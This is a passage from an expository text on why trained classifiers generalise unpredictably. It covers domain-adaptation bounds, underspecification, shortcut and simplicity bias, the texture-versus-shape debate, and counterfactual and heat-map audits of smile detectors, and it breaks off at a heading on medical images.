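The theorem does not address how the new objects are related to the old ones. Engineers usually know something about this. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) worked out what that knowledge lets engineers guarantee. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on existing users' email and then given to a new user, who receives different messages.

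Let S be the process that produced the training inputs, T the process that produces the inputs in use, and H the set of all classifiers that the training method could return. Then for every classifier h in H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The left-hand side is the classifier's error rate in use, which is what its makers want to know. A held-out test estimates ε_S(h), the classifier's error rate on inputs from the training process.

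The quantity d(S, T) is the divergence between the two kinds of input. Any two classifiers in H disagree at some rate on inputs from S and at some rate on inputs from T. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two rates for any pair in H, so it depends on the classifiers as well as the inputs. Two sets of pictures may look very different to a person and still have a small divergence, if no pair of classifiers in H disagrees much more often on one set than on the other.

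The last term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the smallest sum of error rates on S and T that any single classifier in H achieves. In the spam example, λ is small if the old users and the new one agree about what counts as spam and some filter in H closely matches their shared judgment. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both S and T, so there is little reason to expect training on S to produce one that works on T.

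To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with the smallest total error. In use, h can be wrong only on inputs where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. They disagree in use at most ½ d(S, T) more often than in training, and in training they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates and ½ d(S, T) gives the bound.

The faces with HAPPY and SAD printed on them can be used to check the bound. If the pictures in use are spread evenly over the four combinations of expression and word, the expression classifier and the word classifier disagree on half of them. They never disagreed in training, so half the divergence is 0.5. The expression classifier is right everywhere, so λ is zero. The word classifier made no errors in training, so the bound on its error rate in use is 0.5, which is also its actual error rate.

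The bound is weaker when the two kinds of input do not overlap, as when the classifier trains on photographs and then receives only drawings. If H contains all 256 concepts, it includes pairs that agree on every photograph and disagree on every drawing. Half the divergence is then 1, its highest possible value, and the upper bound on the error rate is 100 per cent or more. Every classifier satisfies that bound, so it does not show whether this one will succeed or fail on drawings. The classifier might still be right about every drawing.

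A smaller H can restore the assurance, but only if it still contains the intended concept. If H contains only "the mouth turns up" and "the mouth turns down", the two classifiers disagree on every photograph and every drawing, so the divergence is zero even though no drawing appeared in training. If the trainers want upturned mouths in drawings to count, λ is also zero, and the bound guarantees that a classifier with no errors on photographs will make none on drawings. But if they want to reject all drawings, and half of those in use have upturned mouths, the better of the two classifiers is wrong about half the drawings, and λ rises to 0.5.

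Ben-David and colleagues show that engineers can estimate the divergence from unlabelled examples if H is not too complex. They cannot estimate λ this way because it depends on the correct labels for the new inputs, so in practice they have to assume it is small. H is also enormous for a large neural network, which can fit almost any labelling of its training pictures, including a random one. The bound still holds for such a network, but it rarely guarantees much about a new kind of input.

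### Does training actually produce different classifiers?

The alternative concepts that a learning method might find would matter much less if training always found the same one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested this by training networks many times and comparing the results. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source.

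In one experiment, researchers trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into a thousand categories. The copies had the same data and settings and differed only in the random seed, a number that determines details such as the network's starting values and the order of the training examples.

The fifty copies performed almost identically on the ordinary ImageNet test, with an average accuracy of about 76 per cent and a standard deviation of about a tenth of a percentage point. The researchers then ran stress tests, which use inputs altered or chosen to differ from the training data in a particular way. On pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to about 20 per cent, and the standard deviation rose to more than two points. The ordinary test scores would have been almost no help in predicting which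 copy would be most accurate on pixelated photographs.

Another stress test used ObjectNet, a collection of photographs showing household objects in unusual positions and settings. The copies had similar scores, but two copies disagreed on roughly half the ObjectNet pictures, compared with about 16 per cent of the ordinary test pictures. Some of that increase is to be expected, because the copies classified only a quarter of the ObjectNet pictures correctly, and two classifiers that are both wrong can easily give different wrong answers.

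More training data did not remove the effect. The researchers also tested thirty versions of BiT, a larger network first trained on a much bigger collection of images. The versions shared this earlier training and differed only in the final stage, when they learned the ImageNet categories. They averaged about 86 per cent on the ordinary test and did far better than the ResNet copies on the altered pictures. But their scores on low-contrast pictures still had a standard deviation of about two points.

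The pattern also appeared outside photography. Networks that looked for eye disease in retinal scans performed similarly on scans from familiar cameras but varied more on scans from a type of camera absent from training. Networks that diagnosed skin conditions varied in how well they worked on different skin types. D'Amour and colleagues also built a hundred predictors from BERT, a network trained on large amounts of text, and found that predictors with similar test scores relied to different degrees on gender stereotypes about occupations. They found differences among models that predicted kidney injury from hospital records as well. Some of the medical stress tests contained few examples, and the researchers caution that sampling noise may account for part of the variation in those results.

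The copies nevertheless differed much less than one might expect from the counting argument. On pixelated pictures, all fifty ResNet copies lost more than half their accuracy, and the gaps between them were small compared with that shared loss. Changing the seed altered the details of what a network learned but evidently left much of it the same.

### What the count leaves out

That common behaviour supports the main objection to the counting argument. The number of concepts that fit the data is no guide to which one training will find, because the choice among them is not random. If it were, a network trained to sort photographs into two classes would classify only half of new photographs correctly, since the concepts that fit the training labels split evenly on every unseen picture. Networks routinely do far better. The number of unintended concepts therefore does not prove that a network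 will go wrong on drawings, since the same reasoning would wrongly predict that it will go wrong on new photographs.

The count also includes concepts that no network could learn. A network with a million adjustable numbers, each stored in 32 bits, has at most 2^32,000,000 possible settings. It can therefore represent at most that many concepts, which is far fewer than 2^(2^65,536). Choosing such a network rules out nearly every concept before anyone labels a picture, and the way training adjusts the numbers favours some of the remaining concepts over others.

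The objection rules out getting a probability from the count, but it relies on the more limited claim in *Magical Categories* that inductive bias determines the choice among concepts. If networks do well on new photographs even though the labels allow many other answers, something besides the labels must determine which answer they learn, whether that is the network's design, the training procedure or what the network learned earlier.

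Also, a bias that works on photographs may not work on drawings. Engineers keep the designs and procedures that score well on held-out tests, so they select biases that suit the inputs in those tests. If those inputs are all photographs, a bias towards "any upturned mouth" and a bias towards "an upturned mouth in a photograph" would get the same score.

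## Which of the possible concepts does a neural network learn?

Many concepts fit the labels, but networks trained in the same way tend to make similar mistakes, so the choice among those concepts must follow some pattern. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains the choice by two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how often the feature agrees with the label in the training data. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input and use it. If a printed word matches the expression on 95 per cent of the training faces, its predictivity is 0.95 whatever the size of the letters, but the word is much more available when the letters fill half the picture than when they take up only a few faint pixels.

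### A case small enough to work out by hand

Suppose each input is two numbers, a core feature and a shortcut. For positive examples, the core feature is +1 and the shortcut is +3. For negative examples, they are −1 and −3. Both perfectly predict the label and differ only in size. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero.

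Gradient descent, the standard training method, starts here with both weights at zero and repeatedly moves them in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In a linear classifier, each example moves the weights in the direction of its input multiplied by its label. This direction is (1, 3) for a positive example and −1 × (−1, −3), which is also (1, 3), for a negative one. Since every example moves the weights in the same direction, they stay in the ratio 1 to 3 however long training lasts.

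If training continues until the scores on the examples are exactly +1 and −1, the weights are 0.1 and 0.3. On the conflict example (1, −3), where the core feature indicates "positive" and the shortcut "negative", the score is then 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. In general, the score is a positive multiple of 1 − 9 = −8, so the classifier follows the shortcut. The shortcut's size counts twice because its weight grows three times as fast as the core feature's and then multiplies a number three times as large.

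The labels alone do not determine this result, because weights of 1 on the core feature and 0 on the shortcut would also fit every training example and would get the conflict example right. Gradient descent from zero finds a different perfect fit, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, and that is its inductive bias in this case. The result also depends on the units. If the shortcut were recorded as +⅓ or −⅓, the conflict example's score would be proportional to 1 − 1/9, which is positive, so the same procedure would follow the core feature.

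A few conflict examples in the training data change the result, though slowly. If the shortcut has the wrong sign in one training example out of twenty, only the weights (1, 0) fit every example, and gradient descent on the squared error eventually reaches them. But it first moves in a direction close to (1, 3.3), and it makes the remaining correction about 56 times more slowly. (The two speeds are proportional to the eigenvalues, about 9.83 and 0.17, of the matrix of average feature products, which has rows (1, 2.7) and (2.7, 9).) Stopping training early would therefore produce a classifier that still follows the shortcut.

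### Trading predictivity against availability

Hermann and colleagues built data sets in which they could set the two properties separately. A core feature matched the label in 90 per cent of examples, and a shortcut feature matched it in 90 per cent or fewer. They multiplied each feature by its own scale, spread it across 100 input numbers, and added the two together. Raising the shortcut's scale made it more available without changing how often it matched the label.

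When the shortcut and core features are noisy and correlated, even the statistically optimal classifier uses both to some extent. The researchers tested each network on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features and measured how much its answers followed the shortcut rather than the core feature. They then subtracted the same measure for the optimal classifier and called the difference shortcut bias.

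Networks with eight layers showed a shortcut bias when the two features were equally predictive and the shortcut had the larger scale. If the shortcut's scale was large enough, they followed it even when it was less predictive. In one setting, where the shortcut was right 85 per cent of the time and had 64 times the scale of the core feature, the bias grew as the researchers added layers. Linear networks showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

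The linear result differs from the case worked by hand, where a linear classifier followed the shortcut, because the noisy features in these experiments produced many conflict examples. Those examples determine the best linear weights. If a feature's scale is tripled, a fully trained linear classifier can divide that feature's weight by three and give the same answers.

Hermann and colleagues also proved that linear networks are unbiased, but their theorem concerns how the trained function responds to a small change in a feature's scale, not which feature determines the output when features conflict. For the numbers above, their formula for the linear case gives weights of 1 to 3.

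For a very wide network with one nonlinear hidden layer, they derived an explicit rule. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's scale and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero, in units of the noise. More predictive features have a larger μ. It is about 1.28 for a feature that is right 90 per cent of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85 per cent of the time. By this rule, the network becomes more sensitive to the 85 per cent feature once its scale is more than about 1.24 times that of the 90 per cent feature. A feature that is right 60 per cent of the time would need about five times the scale. These thresholds are only a rough guide, because the derivation assumes much less noise than features with these accuracies have.

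In images, a feature's area has a similar effect to its scale. The researchers drew a circle and a square on each image and used the colour of each shape as one of the two features. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, relied on the larger shape. When the shortcut's shape was four times as large as the other, the classifier relied on it even if its colour was less predictive.

They then used photographs from Waterbirds, keeping the bird's predictivity at 0.99 while making the background more predictive. Accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell far more than it would have for an optimal classifier. It recovered when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or took away the background's colour. Each of these changes makes the background harder to use without changing the correct label.

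In another experiment, they trained networks on celebrity photographs to predict whether people had labelled a face "attractive". Smiling, usually the intended concept, was here the feature that was not supposed to count. As smiling became more predictive of the label in training, accuracy fell sharply on faces where the two disagreed. Smiling is evidently available enough for networks to use it as a shortcut when they are trained to predict something else.

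### Simplicity bias

A feature's availability also depends on how complicated a rule it requires. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured this by counting the straight pieces in the simplest boundary that gets the best possible accuracy from the feature. In their example of telling white swans from bears, a simple rule based on colour works except on polar bears, while a rule based on shape could be almost perfect but needs a more complicated boundary.

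Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. Shah and colleagues tested its strength with inputs of 50 numbers, any one of which was enough to predict the label perfectly. For the first number, a single threshold separated the classes. For each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, so a rule needed four thresholds. After training, the researchers shuffled the first number among the examples to break its connection with the label. The networks could then separate the classes no better than chance. When the researchers shuffled the other 49 numbers instead, the networks still separated the classes perfectly.

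The same pattern appeared in pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. One class had a zero and a car, and the other had a one and a truck. The networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle. They were also highly confident when the complex features contradicted the simple one, so their confidence would not reveal the conflict.

The bias persisted in synthetic data where the simple feature was less predictive than the complex ones. In one dataset, the simple feature alone allowed at most 95 per cent accuracy, while each complex feature allowed 100 per cent. On such data, a network that uses only the simple feature loses accuracy on ordinary held-out examples as well as on conflict examples. Neither combining several networks nor adversarial training (training on deliberately perturbed inputs) removed the bias.

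These data sets are deliberately stark, and networks trained on photographs usually use a mixture of features. The definition of simplicity is also hard to apply to other data, since nobody can count the straight pieces needed to recognise a bird. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) gives a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer. Other researchers define simple features as those that vary slowly across the input, or those that a small network can learn. These definitions probably agree in most cases, but none is standard.

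Simplicity bias can do harm even where there is no obvious shortcut. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, found that it did so even with balanced data, when one group of examples was more complex for the network than another. For example, a smile detector trained on equal numbers of smiling children and adults might still work better on one group than the other.

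### How a shortcut gains its lead during training

In the case worked by hand, training with a few conflict examples moved quickly in one direction and slowly in another. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, generalise this. The NTK, or neural tangent kernel, records for each pair of inputs how much a small training step on one changes the network's output on the other. Mathematicians can break the kernel into separate patterns, called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue λ that gives its speed. In the simplest setting, the remaining error along each pattern after time t is

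error(t) = error(0) × e^(−ηλt),

where η is the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Patterns with large eigenvalues therefore come first.

Lim and colleagues showed that, in linear networks, the large eigenvalues belong to features shared by large groups of training examples. In a typical biased data set, the shortcut agrees with the label in about 95 per cent of the examples, so the pattern that fits this majority has a large eigenvalue and the network learns it early.

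The lead can also last after training has finished. If the centres of the groups are at right angles to one another, the final weight on group k has the size

w_k = π_k m / (σ² + π_k m²),

where π_k is the group's share of the examples, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and σ² is the average spread within groups. With m and σ² both equal to 1, a group with 45 per cent of the examples gets a weight of 0.31 and a group with 5 per cent gets 0.05. If the spread is only 0.001, the weights are 0.998 and 0.980. So the rare examples lose influence only when examples within a group vary, as photographs always do.

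Lim and colleagues showed that a shortcut can still dominate when a training method limits the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples. The tendency of training to maximise the margin, to which many researchers attribute shortcuts, therefore cannot be the whole cause. The proofs cover linear networks. Lim and colleagues also mapped which parts of a picture the leading patterns depended on in small nonlinear networks. These were mostly the added patch in marked digits, the background in Waterbirds, and the edges of the face or the background in a task about hair colour.

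Training settings also affect which concept a network learns. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on coloured digits. The networks learned the colour quickly, and the digit became dominant only later. They relied more on colour when the pictures contained random noise, and less when trained with smaller batches (fewer examples per update). The researchers also derived an advantage for small batches from theory, but they had to assume that the network already contains separate parts for the core feature and the shortcut.

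Barsbey and colleagues found that large learning rates make networks rely more on core features, and they connect this with confident mistakes on conflict examples. Both findings come from training sets that include such examples. Without conflict examples, as in the original two-number case, every update points along (1, 3), so neither the batch size nor the learning rate can change the ratio of the weights.

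### Where in the network the shortcut arises

A deep network processes an input in successive layers, so it might be possible to find a shortcut in one layer and remove it. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) looked for such a layer in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*. They divided each network into six blocks and trained two versions in parallel, one on data with a shortcut and one on data without. They had the versions share some blocks but not others so that they could measure how much each block contributed to the extra errors caused by the shortcut.

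One of their shortcuts was a handwritten digit blended into the corner of small photographs and matched to the object's class. When the digit was strongly visible and matched the class in nearly every training picture, ResNet-18's error rate on pictures with digits unrelated to the class rose from 4.3 to 25.3 per cent. No single block accounted for the increase. The earlier and middle blocks mostly made the shortcut easy for later ones to use. Networks generally encoded the corner digit earlier than the link between gender and hair colour in celebrity photographs. This seems natural, since recognising gender takes more processing than recognising a mark in a fixed place.

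In the runs with the most frequent shortcuts, the final layer accounted for 67 to 88 per cent of what Tsoy and Konstantinov call core feature forgetting. By their definition, training only that layer on clean data would remove the same share of the extra errors. The earlier layers must therefore still have contained much of the information about the core feature, which the final layer did not use. However, these networks had already been trained on ImageNet, so they had learned to recognise many objects before they were trained on pictures with the shortcut. A network trained from scratch on biased pictures might contain less information about the core feature to recover.

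### Does the choice depend on the type of network?

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next, with a small transformer, the design behind most language models. The difficulty of each feature could be set exactly. Each feature was a string of bits, and its value depended on whether a hidden half of the bits contained an odd or even number of ones. This is hard to learn because knowing only some of the relevant bits gives no information about the answer. Longer strings made a feature less available, and random errors in the labels made it less predictive.

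The transformers performed better than the perceptrons with noise but worse with long strings, and extra data widened the difference. Paren attributes this to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers, which kept them from memorising random errors but also from finding complicated rules.

He then combined five short features that were each right 60 per cent of the time with one longer feature that was always right. With 8,000 training examples, both types of network reached about 99.9 per cent training accuracy. Yet they struggled to use the reliable feature when it was ten or more bits long, unless the weak features were only two bits long. Unlimited fresh examples helped the perceptrons but often made the transformers worse.

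In a simpler test with one strong and one weaker feature, both the transformers and the perceptrons used the stronger one once they had at least 80,000 training examples. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the perceptrons and used different training settings, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture. Still, it suggests that a single ranking of features by availability is unlikely to hold for every network.

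The same experiments also include a case where simplicity bias helped. Both types of network learned a 16-bit rule perfectly from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the 65,536 possible strings. Countless other rules fitted those examples, but the networks learned the one that Paren intended.

### Texture or shape?

The best-known dispute about feature choice concerns photographs of ordinary objects. A cat has the outline of a cat and the fur of a cat, and either would usually be enough to identify it. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made conflict examples by style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. (CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, apply the same small pattern detectors across the whole image.)

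One of these pictures had the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. A standard ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9 per cent, "indri" (a lemur) 26.4 per cent and "black swan" 9.6 per cent, leaving almost nothing for any kind of cat. Shown only a patch of elephant skin, it gave "Indian elephant" 81.4 per cent. Across all the conflict pictures, networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified by texture, while people mostly classified by shape.

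The same type of network learned to use shape when the researchers trained it on a stylised copy of ImageNet, in which an object's surface texture was less useful for identifying it. So the network's design alone could not explain the original result.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute what the conflict pictures show. They point out that the "texture" often included colours and recognisable parts of the second object, and that it covered the whole picture, including the background, while the shape belonged to one object. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, the pictures made texture more available. Burgert and colleagues describe a supporting experiment by Tartaglini and colleagues (2022), in which networks increasingly classified by shape as the background texture faded. Burgert and colleagues add that the people in the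 original study answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

They instead weakened one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs from 16 everyday categories and showed them to 20 people for a fifth of a second each. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A three-by-three grid mainly disturbed the overall outline, while a six-by-six grid also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps most edges, and removed colour by converting pictures to grey. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained.

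| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |

Breaking up local shapes reduced the standard network's accuracy by far the most, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relied mainly on those shapes. A network of the same design, trained with a better procedure, kept more than twice as much accuracy when local shapes were broken up.

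The columns are not quite comparable, because the methods differ in strength. By the researchers' measures, shuffling a six-by-six grid left about 18 per cent of the shape information, whereas smoothing left about 52 per cent of the texture. A stronger filter might have reduced accuracy further. But the standard network lost almost three quarters of its accuracy after shuffling, even though the measures of texture were unchanged. A classifier that needed only texture should have done much better, although the artificial edges between the pieces may have caused some of the loss.

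The earlier contrast with people also partly holds. The standard network lost a fifth of its accuracy after smoothing, while people lost almost none. This suggests that the network depended on texture more than people do, though it seems to have depended most on local shape.

The two methods can disagree about the same classifier, even with no noise or flaws in the test. Removing a feature measures how well the classifier performs without it, while a conflict measures which of two features outweighs the other. For example, the classifier with weights 0.1 and 0.3 scores 0.1 on the input (1, 0), where the shortcut is missing, and 0.9 on (0, 3), where the core feature is missing. It is right both times, so a test that removes one feature at a time would find that it needs neither feature, even though it follows the shortcut on every conflict example.

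The choice of test should therefore depend on the inputs people expect in use. If a smiling face may appear with the word SAD, they need to know which feature the classifier follows. A tiny smiley face has a curved mouth but no skin, so it is more like a picture with a feature missing than one with conflicting features. However, smoothing a photograph removes much less than a drawing leaves out.

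Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on medical images, where it relied more on colour, and on aerial and satellite images, where it relied more on texture. Colour and texture may define the categories in those fields, so the networks were not necessarily taking a shortcut. The differences suggest that this type of network has no fixed preference for either texture or shape.

### Can anyone predict which feature will win?

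If two features predict the label equally well, the evidence suggests that a network is more likely to learn the one that covers more of the picture, varies over a larger range or needs a simpler rule. An engineer can sometimes check which feature is favored before training. In 2020, Hermann and Andrew Lampinen found that, of two equally predictive features, networks usually came to represent the one that a linear classifier could extract more easily from the untrained network. Lim and colleagues measured a feature's availability by how closely it matches the leading eigenfunctions. In real pictures, availability tended to be higher for known shortcuts than for core features.

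It is harder to predict which feature a network will learn when the more available feature is less predictive, because there is no general scale for comparing availability with predictiveness. The product aμ provides one for a simplified network, but nobody knows how to assign a value of a to "background" or "fur". Which feature the network learns also depends on the type of network, the training settings and the number of conflict examples.

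These findings suggest that a network trained from scratch on photographs of smiling and frowning faces would learn a concept based on local patterns around the mouth. They give little reason to expect it to learn the concept of a living person, which is more complicated and doesn't improve accuracy when every photograph shows one. But teeth, creased cheeks and the shading of the lips may predict the label just as well as an upturned curve while covering more pixels. A network that relied on those features could reject the smiley face because it lacks them, which has nothing to do with what the trainers meant.

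## What have smile detectors and other real classifiers learned instead?

Several research teams have tested trained smile detectors by altering pictures of faces and recording how the outputs changed. The detectors responded to smiles, but some also responded to makeup, hair and skin colour. Other researchers have found shortcuts in medical classifiers. These cases are much better supported than some of the field's most famous stories, one of which probably never happened.

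### Changing one thing about a face

A counterfactual test changes one property of an input, holds the rest fixed, and checks whether the answer changes. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) illustrates this with a study of hiring. Researchers submitted résumés that differed only in the applicant's name, John or Jennifer, for a job as a laboratory manager. The faculty members who judged them were more likely to favour John, so the name must have been the reason.

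Makeup in a photograph is much harder to change on its own than a name on a résumé. If someone posed twice, with and without makeup, their two smiles would not match exactly. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by using a neural network to generate the faces.

They first trained an ordinary smile classifier on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes, including smiling, heavy makeup and beards. It classified about 89.3 per cent of the pictures correctly. Its accuracy was similar across groups of people, but the kinds of mistakes it made differed between groups. The table gives some of the results in per cent.

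| People in the picture | Accuracy | Not smiling, but classified as smiling | Smiling, but classified as not smiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| With heavy makeup | 90.2 | 19.0 | 4.1 |
| Without heavy makeup | 88.7 | 12.3 | 9.8 |
| With a goatee | 88.6 | 10.5 | 13.0 |
| Without a goatee | 89.4 | 14.7 | 6.7 |
| Young | 90.0 | 13.4 | 6.5 |
| Not young | 87.2 | 17.7 | 8.2 |

The classifier was more likely to predict "smiling" for people in heavy makeup and "not smiling" for people with goatees. In each case one kind of error rose while the other fell, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Both kinds of error were more common for older people, which suggests that their faces were harder to classify, not that the classifier treated signs of age as evidence for or against a smile.

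These figures don't show that makeup itself caused the errors. Celebrities in heavy makeup may also differ from the others in hair, pose or lighting, and their resting expressions may be closer to a smile. To separate these possibilities, Denton and colleagues needed pairs of pictures that differed only in the makeup.

The researchers trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network, the generator, produces pictures and another is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. The trained generator, G, turns a list of 128 numbers, called a latent code, into a picture of a face. Small changes to the code make small changes to the face.

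To find the direction that adds makeup, the researchers collected the codes of 800 faces with heavy makeup and 800 without, fitted a flat boundary between the two sets, and took the direction d at right angles to it. They made smiling equally common in both sets, because otherwise the makeup direction would have added smiles as well. If z is the code of the original face, z + d is the code of the same face with more makeup, and z − d with less.

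Let f be the classifier's score, from 0 for "not smiling" to 1 for "smiling". Denton and colleagues define the score sensitivity as the average change that the edit produces:

S(d) = E[f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z))].

S measures only the net shift in scores. If makeup raised the score by 0.2 on half the faces and lowered it by 0.2 on the other half, S would be zero even though makeup changed every score. So the researchers also counted how often the label changed from "not smiling" to "smiling" and how often it changed the other way.

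The classifier's scores changed roughly in proportion to the size of the edit. The changes were larger for faces that had scored between 0.3 and 0.7, so the irrelevant features mattered most when the classifier was close to undecided. Some labels flipped when the researchers varied apparent age, blond hair, stubble or makeup, even though the researchers saw no change in expression.

The edits could change more than the intended attribute, because the generator had learned which attributes tend to occur together in photographs of celebrities. Adding makeup often changed the hair, and sometimes added or removed a beard. A flipped label might therefore be due to the hair, although that would also be a shortcut. A more serious possibility is that an edit slightly altered the mouth. Denton and colleagues saw no sign of this, but they relied on their own inspection and left a proper test with human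 raters for later.

### Editing the faces by hand

In *Explainability Requires Interactivity*, Kirchler, Graf and colleagues (2021) let the user control the edits. Their generator builds a picture in layers, and the user can combine settings from several faces layer by layer, perhaps taking skin tone from one and shape from another. The user can also reject any result that changes more than intended.

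The researchers tested a smile classifier on five faces. For one face, the classifier's original prediction was very uncertain. Darker skin and hair produced a confident "not smiling", and moderate makeup produced a confident "smiling", while the mouth stayed almost the same. The researchers suggest that makeup had this effect because the classifier was trained on a version of CelebA, and women photographed at public events are probably more likely than other celebrities both to wear makeup and to smile. Makeup would then be a shortcut that does predict the label. This fits the error rates that Denton and colleagues found, although they tested a different network.

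The results for the other four faces were mixed. Darker skin made a "not smiling" answer more confident on one face, and lighter skin with brighter lighting changed the answer on another from unsure to "smiling". Skin tone hardly affected the answers for the remaining two. Makeup had a smaller effect in the expected direction on one face and the opposite effect on another. An average such as S would partly hide these differences.

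The mouth mattered too. Adding a slight smile to one face correctly changed the classifier's answer to "smiling", but closing an open mouth on two others made the classifier only a little less confident that the person was smiling.

Five hand-picked faces can show that an effect exists but not how common it is. Darker skin is also hard to distinguish from dimmer light in a photograph, and in the most striking example the eyes also became slightly larger when the colour changed. Kirchler and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also tried automatic edits similar to those of Denton and colleagues, but these were worse. The automatic makeup edit changed the shape of the face and even its expression, and the effects they had found by hand no longer showed up clearly.

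Automatic edits can be made more precise. In *Which Style Makes Me Attractive?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) used only directions in a generator's code that change a chosen part of the face and leave the rest nearly unchanged. When they reshaped the outline of a face, its colour also changed until they added a rule that held the colour fixed. With that rule, the outline changed less.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, tested a CelebA smile classifier that was 91 per cent accurate. Their program repeatedly adjusted a face's code in whatever direction changed the classifier's score fastest until the label flipped, so they did not have to choose a feature in advance. In the six examples they discuss, the main visible change was to the smile itself, though in three of them it was subtle.

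This result is reassuring about that classifier, but it doesn't rule out a weaker dependence on makeup. The program follows the direction with the greatest effect, and a small change in makeup could be easy to miss next to a change of expression. Goldwasser and Hooker measured how much other attributes changed for their age, gender and attractiveness classifiers, but not for their smile classifier, because they thought smiling was too straightforward to need it. Together, the audits suggest that smile detectors trained on CelebA rely mainly on the expression, and that other features can change the result in borderline cases.

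None of these tests could have answered Yudkowsky's question about the smiley face, because the generators were trained on photographs of faces and can only produce similar pictures, not a drawing made of two dots and a curve.

### Why heat maps can mislead

A heat map colours each part of a picture by its estimated contribution to the classifier's answer. Kirchler and colleagues used four standard methods to make heat maps of their five faces. The maps mostly highlighted the area around the mouth and, to some extent, the eyes. Anyone who saw only the maps would have concluded that the classifier had learned what its trainers intended.

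This kind of map shows which part of a picture matters, but not which property of that part. If the mouth is bright on the map, the reason could be its shape, its colour or lipstick. Features such as skin tone or overall brightness are even harder to show, because they are spread across the picture.

Heat maps can also highlight a feature that the classifier has not learned to use as a clue. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a classifier that told pictures of horses from pictures of cars. A heat map highlighted a photographer's watermark, which was more common on the horse pictures. Many researchers took this as proof that heat maps can reveal shortcuts. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked whether the map would have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had not learned to use it.

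They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three training sets. In one, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures, so it was a useful clue. In another, it appeared on half of each animal's pictures, so it was no clue. The last set had no watermarks. They then trained networks on each set and compared the heat maps.

The networks had learned different things. Clark and colleagues measured performance as the chance that a network gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat, so guessing would score 0.5. Networks trained with the informative watermark scored 0.92 on pictures like those they were trained on, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained with the uninformative watermark scored about 0.89 in both cases.

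The heat maps hardly reflected this difference. All five methods tested assigned the watermarked area about twice the average importance whenever a watermark was present, whatever the network had learned. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained between 45 and 67 per cent of the variation in that area's importance. Whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training explained only 2 or 3 per cent. The area's importance was highest for networks trained without any watermarks.

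A simple edge-finding filter, which uses no trained network, produced similar maps. The researchers also reversed the brightness scale, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures looked the same to a person, and the retrained networks performed about as well as before. But with two of the methods, the watermark now lowered the importance assigned to its area instead of raising it.

A network might respond to an uninformative watermark without using it as a shortcut. The mark covers part of the picture, and the network may need to correct for it to recognise the animal underneath. A heat map that highlighted the watermark would then be accurate in a sense, but useless for finding shortcuts. This can't explain the results for networks trained without watermarks, because they had no opportunity to learn such a correction.

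Clark and colleagues show that the heat map alone was weak evidence that Lapuschkin's program relied on the watermark, though the program may still have done so. The same doubt applies to the heat maps of smiling faces, since lips and teeth have strong contrasts that such methods might highlight whatever the classifier had learned. This remains a suspicion, because Clark and colleagues tested only one of the four methods that Kirchler and colleagues used. A heat map can still suggest which feature to investigate, and a counterfactual test can then establish whether that feature affects the classifier's output.

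### Shortcuts in medical images

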